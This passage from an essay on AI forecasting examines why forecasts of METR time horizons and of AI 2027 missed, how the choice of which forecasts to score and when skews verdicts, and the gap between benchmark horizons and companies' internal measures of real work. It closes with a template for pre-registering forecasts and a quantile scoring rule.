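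Todd gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. For METR's time horizon, the halfway point between the seven-month and four-month trends would have been about 17 hours by November 2026, less than half the measured figure. Todd also underestimated how quickly low scores rise. On a test where AI models are improving steadily, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

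Mathematics scores, programming scores, time horizons and revenue all rose faster than expected after developers began to train reasoning models. These results should therefore not be counted as many separate pieces of evidence that forecasters are too cautious, and the next results could fall below forecasts.

*AI 2027* was one of the fastest well-known forecasts, and progress has been slower than it predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, which they later revised to about 75%. The grade depends on how they combine the predictions. An average over categories gives between 58% and 66%, while individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. A forecaster could therefore search for a scoring method that gives a good grade, just as one can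 search for a model that gives a good fit, but Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures.

### Which forecasts get remembered

The choice of which forecasts to score can change the verdict, even if each one is judged correctly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers what the site calls the loudest public predictions, and its results are nearly the opposite of Todd's conclusion. By August, five of these predictions had been settled, and one had come true. The other four, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, overestimated how much would happen by their deadlines.

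Checking a loud skeptic's forecasts gives yet another impression. *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* examines the record of Zitron, the most widely cited skeptic its author, danluu, had come across. In November 2024, Zitron described Meta as a dying company, but its revenue grew by 22% in 2025. Each of these collections may grade its forecasts correctly, but people had noticed those forecasts because they were extreme.

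How accurate a forecast looks also depends on when it is scored. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research looked back at arguments that very fast progress might already have brought an eight-hour time horizon. GPT-5 had just reached 2.3 hours, so they looked badly wrong. Six months later, METR's published figure for Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours. A panel like LEAP avoids much of this selection because its members answer fixed questions by fixed dates, and every answer is kept.

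### Wrong trend or wrong measure

METR's seven-month forecast was wrong on its own measure, which rose faster than predicted. Even an accurate forecast can mislead if its measure has little to do with what readers care about. Naam (2026) makes this criticism of benchmark time horizons in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

Naam compares the time horizons implied by benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google found in their own employees' work. At 80% success, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same AI models. The horizon in the *AI 2027* scenario is more than 110 times too high on both comparisons. For the frontier as a whole on 1 September 2026, Naam estimates an 80% benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the 12 minutes that OpenAI's central estimate implies for its agents.

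The OpenAI figures come from OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November. They look much better at lower reliability. Agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in September, made the stronger claim that its system could complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both claims can be true, because a carefully specified task is easier than an ordinary request from a colleague.

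Critics reasonably replied that the ECI might be the wrong measure for this comparison. Naam converted ECI scores into horizons instead of using horizons that METR had measured. In October, Todd thought METR's own 80% horizon was on track to reach about six hours by the end of the year. Replacing 26.7 hours with six lowers the ratio from 133 to 30, so the conversion accounts for a large part of the gap, but a ratio of 30 still needs explaining.

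Part of the remaining gap may come from whose time is counted. METR times people who are new to a task, whereas OpenAI's researchers know their own projects. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to resolve a few of METR's own software issues. If that ratio held for OpenAI's research, a task that takes an insider 12 minutes would take an outsider between one and 3.6 hours. METR's six hours would then be two to six times as long. The ratio comes from a small sample of a different kind of work, so this calculation gives only a rough idea of how much it matters whose time is counted.

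Critics also pointed out that some delegated tasks may be impossible. This affects an 80% threshold far more than a 50% one. If 15% of tasks are impossible because of a faulty instruction or an idea that doesn't work, an agent must finish 94% of the remaining tasks to finish 80% of them all. With a success curve of typical steepness (a β of 0.87), that cuts the measured 80% horizon by a factor of five and the 50% horizon by a factor of 1.5.

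The remaining reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Outsiders can't test this properly because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, but there is some evidence against it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six AI models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Fable 5.2 is also tied with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra for the top score on the ECI.

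METR's November results also support Naam's general point. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that a computer can grade, and AI models seem weaker on tasks that require judgment.

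As with errors in the level and slope of a trend, whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. At 3.6 months per doubling, a constant factor of 30 delays the same milestone in real work by about 18 months, while a widening gap keeps adding to the delay. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than benchmark extrapolations between June and October. That is a short period, and OpenAI had noted in September that its agents were taking on increasingly complex work. If researchers hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate on tasks of a given length can stay low while ability rises. OpenAI could separate changes in ability from changes in the tasks by running old and new AI models on one fixed sample of its researchers' requests.

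Time horizons might also understate what AI can do. Cotra argues that month-long projects are easier to divide into parts than hour-long ones, so a group of AI agents that can each do 80-hour tasks might manage much larger projects. Cotra doubts this will work fully, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole project. But if it works for many software projects, AI could do a year's work before the date forecast for a single model to reach a one-year horizon.

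### What to register beforehand

Most of these disputes could have been avoided if the forecaster had written down a few things before the outcome was known. A forecast of time horizons might be registered like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Highest 50% time horizon on METR's November 2026 suite, in working hours |
| Eligible AI models | Those released to the public by 30 June 2027 and measured by 30 September 2027 |
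| Forecast | The 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles |
| Rival | A random walk with drift from the November record, with its own percentiles |
| Score | Quantile score on the logarithm of the horizon |
| If METR changes the suite | Use its published conversion; if there is none, the forecast is void |
| If the suite is too easy | Score only whether the horizon exceeds the highest reliable reading |
| Search | Every specification tried, with its result |
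| Link to real work | A separate forecast for a fixed sample of tasks from a company |

The *quantile score* rewards honest percentiles. For a forecast x of the percentile with probability p, and an outcome y, the penalty is

p × (y − x) if the outcome is higher

(1 − p) × (x − y) if the outcome is lower

If a forecast's 80th percentile is 40 hours, the penalty is 0.8 points for an outcome of 80 hours and 0.2 points for an outcome of 20 hours. Both outcomes are one doubling away from 40 hours, but the higher one is penalized more because the outcome should fall below an 80th percentile most of the time. The forecaster adds up the penalties for all the percentiles and compares the total with the rival forecast's total.

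The entry on the search lets others judge how widely the forecaster looked before choosing a specification. A forecaster who registers several forecasts should list them all publicly in one place, so readers can tell if the forecaster later publicizes only the best one.

New evidence will often arrive before the target date, as it did for Cotra within five weeks. The forecaster should then register a revised forecast beside the old one and score both. A revision made in March can't replace the January forecast as a test of how well the method works a year ahead.
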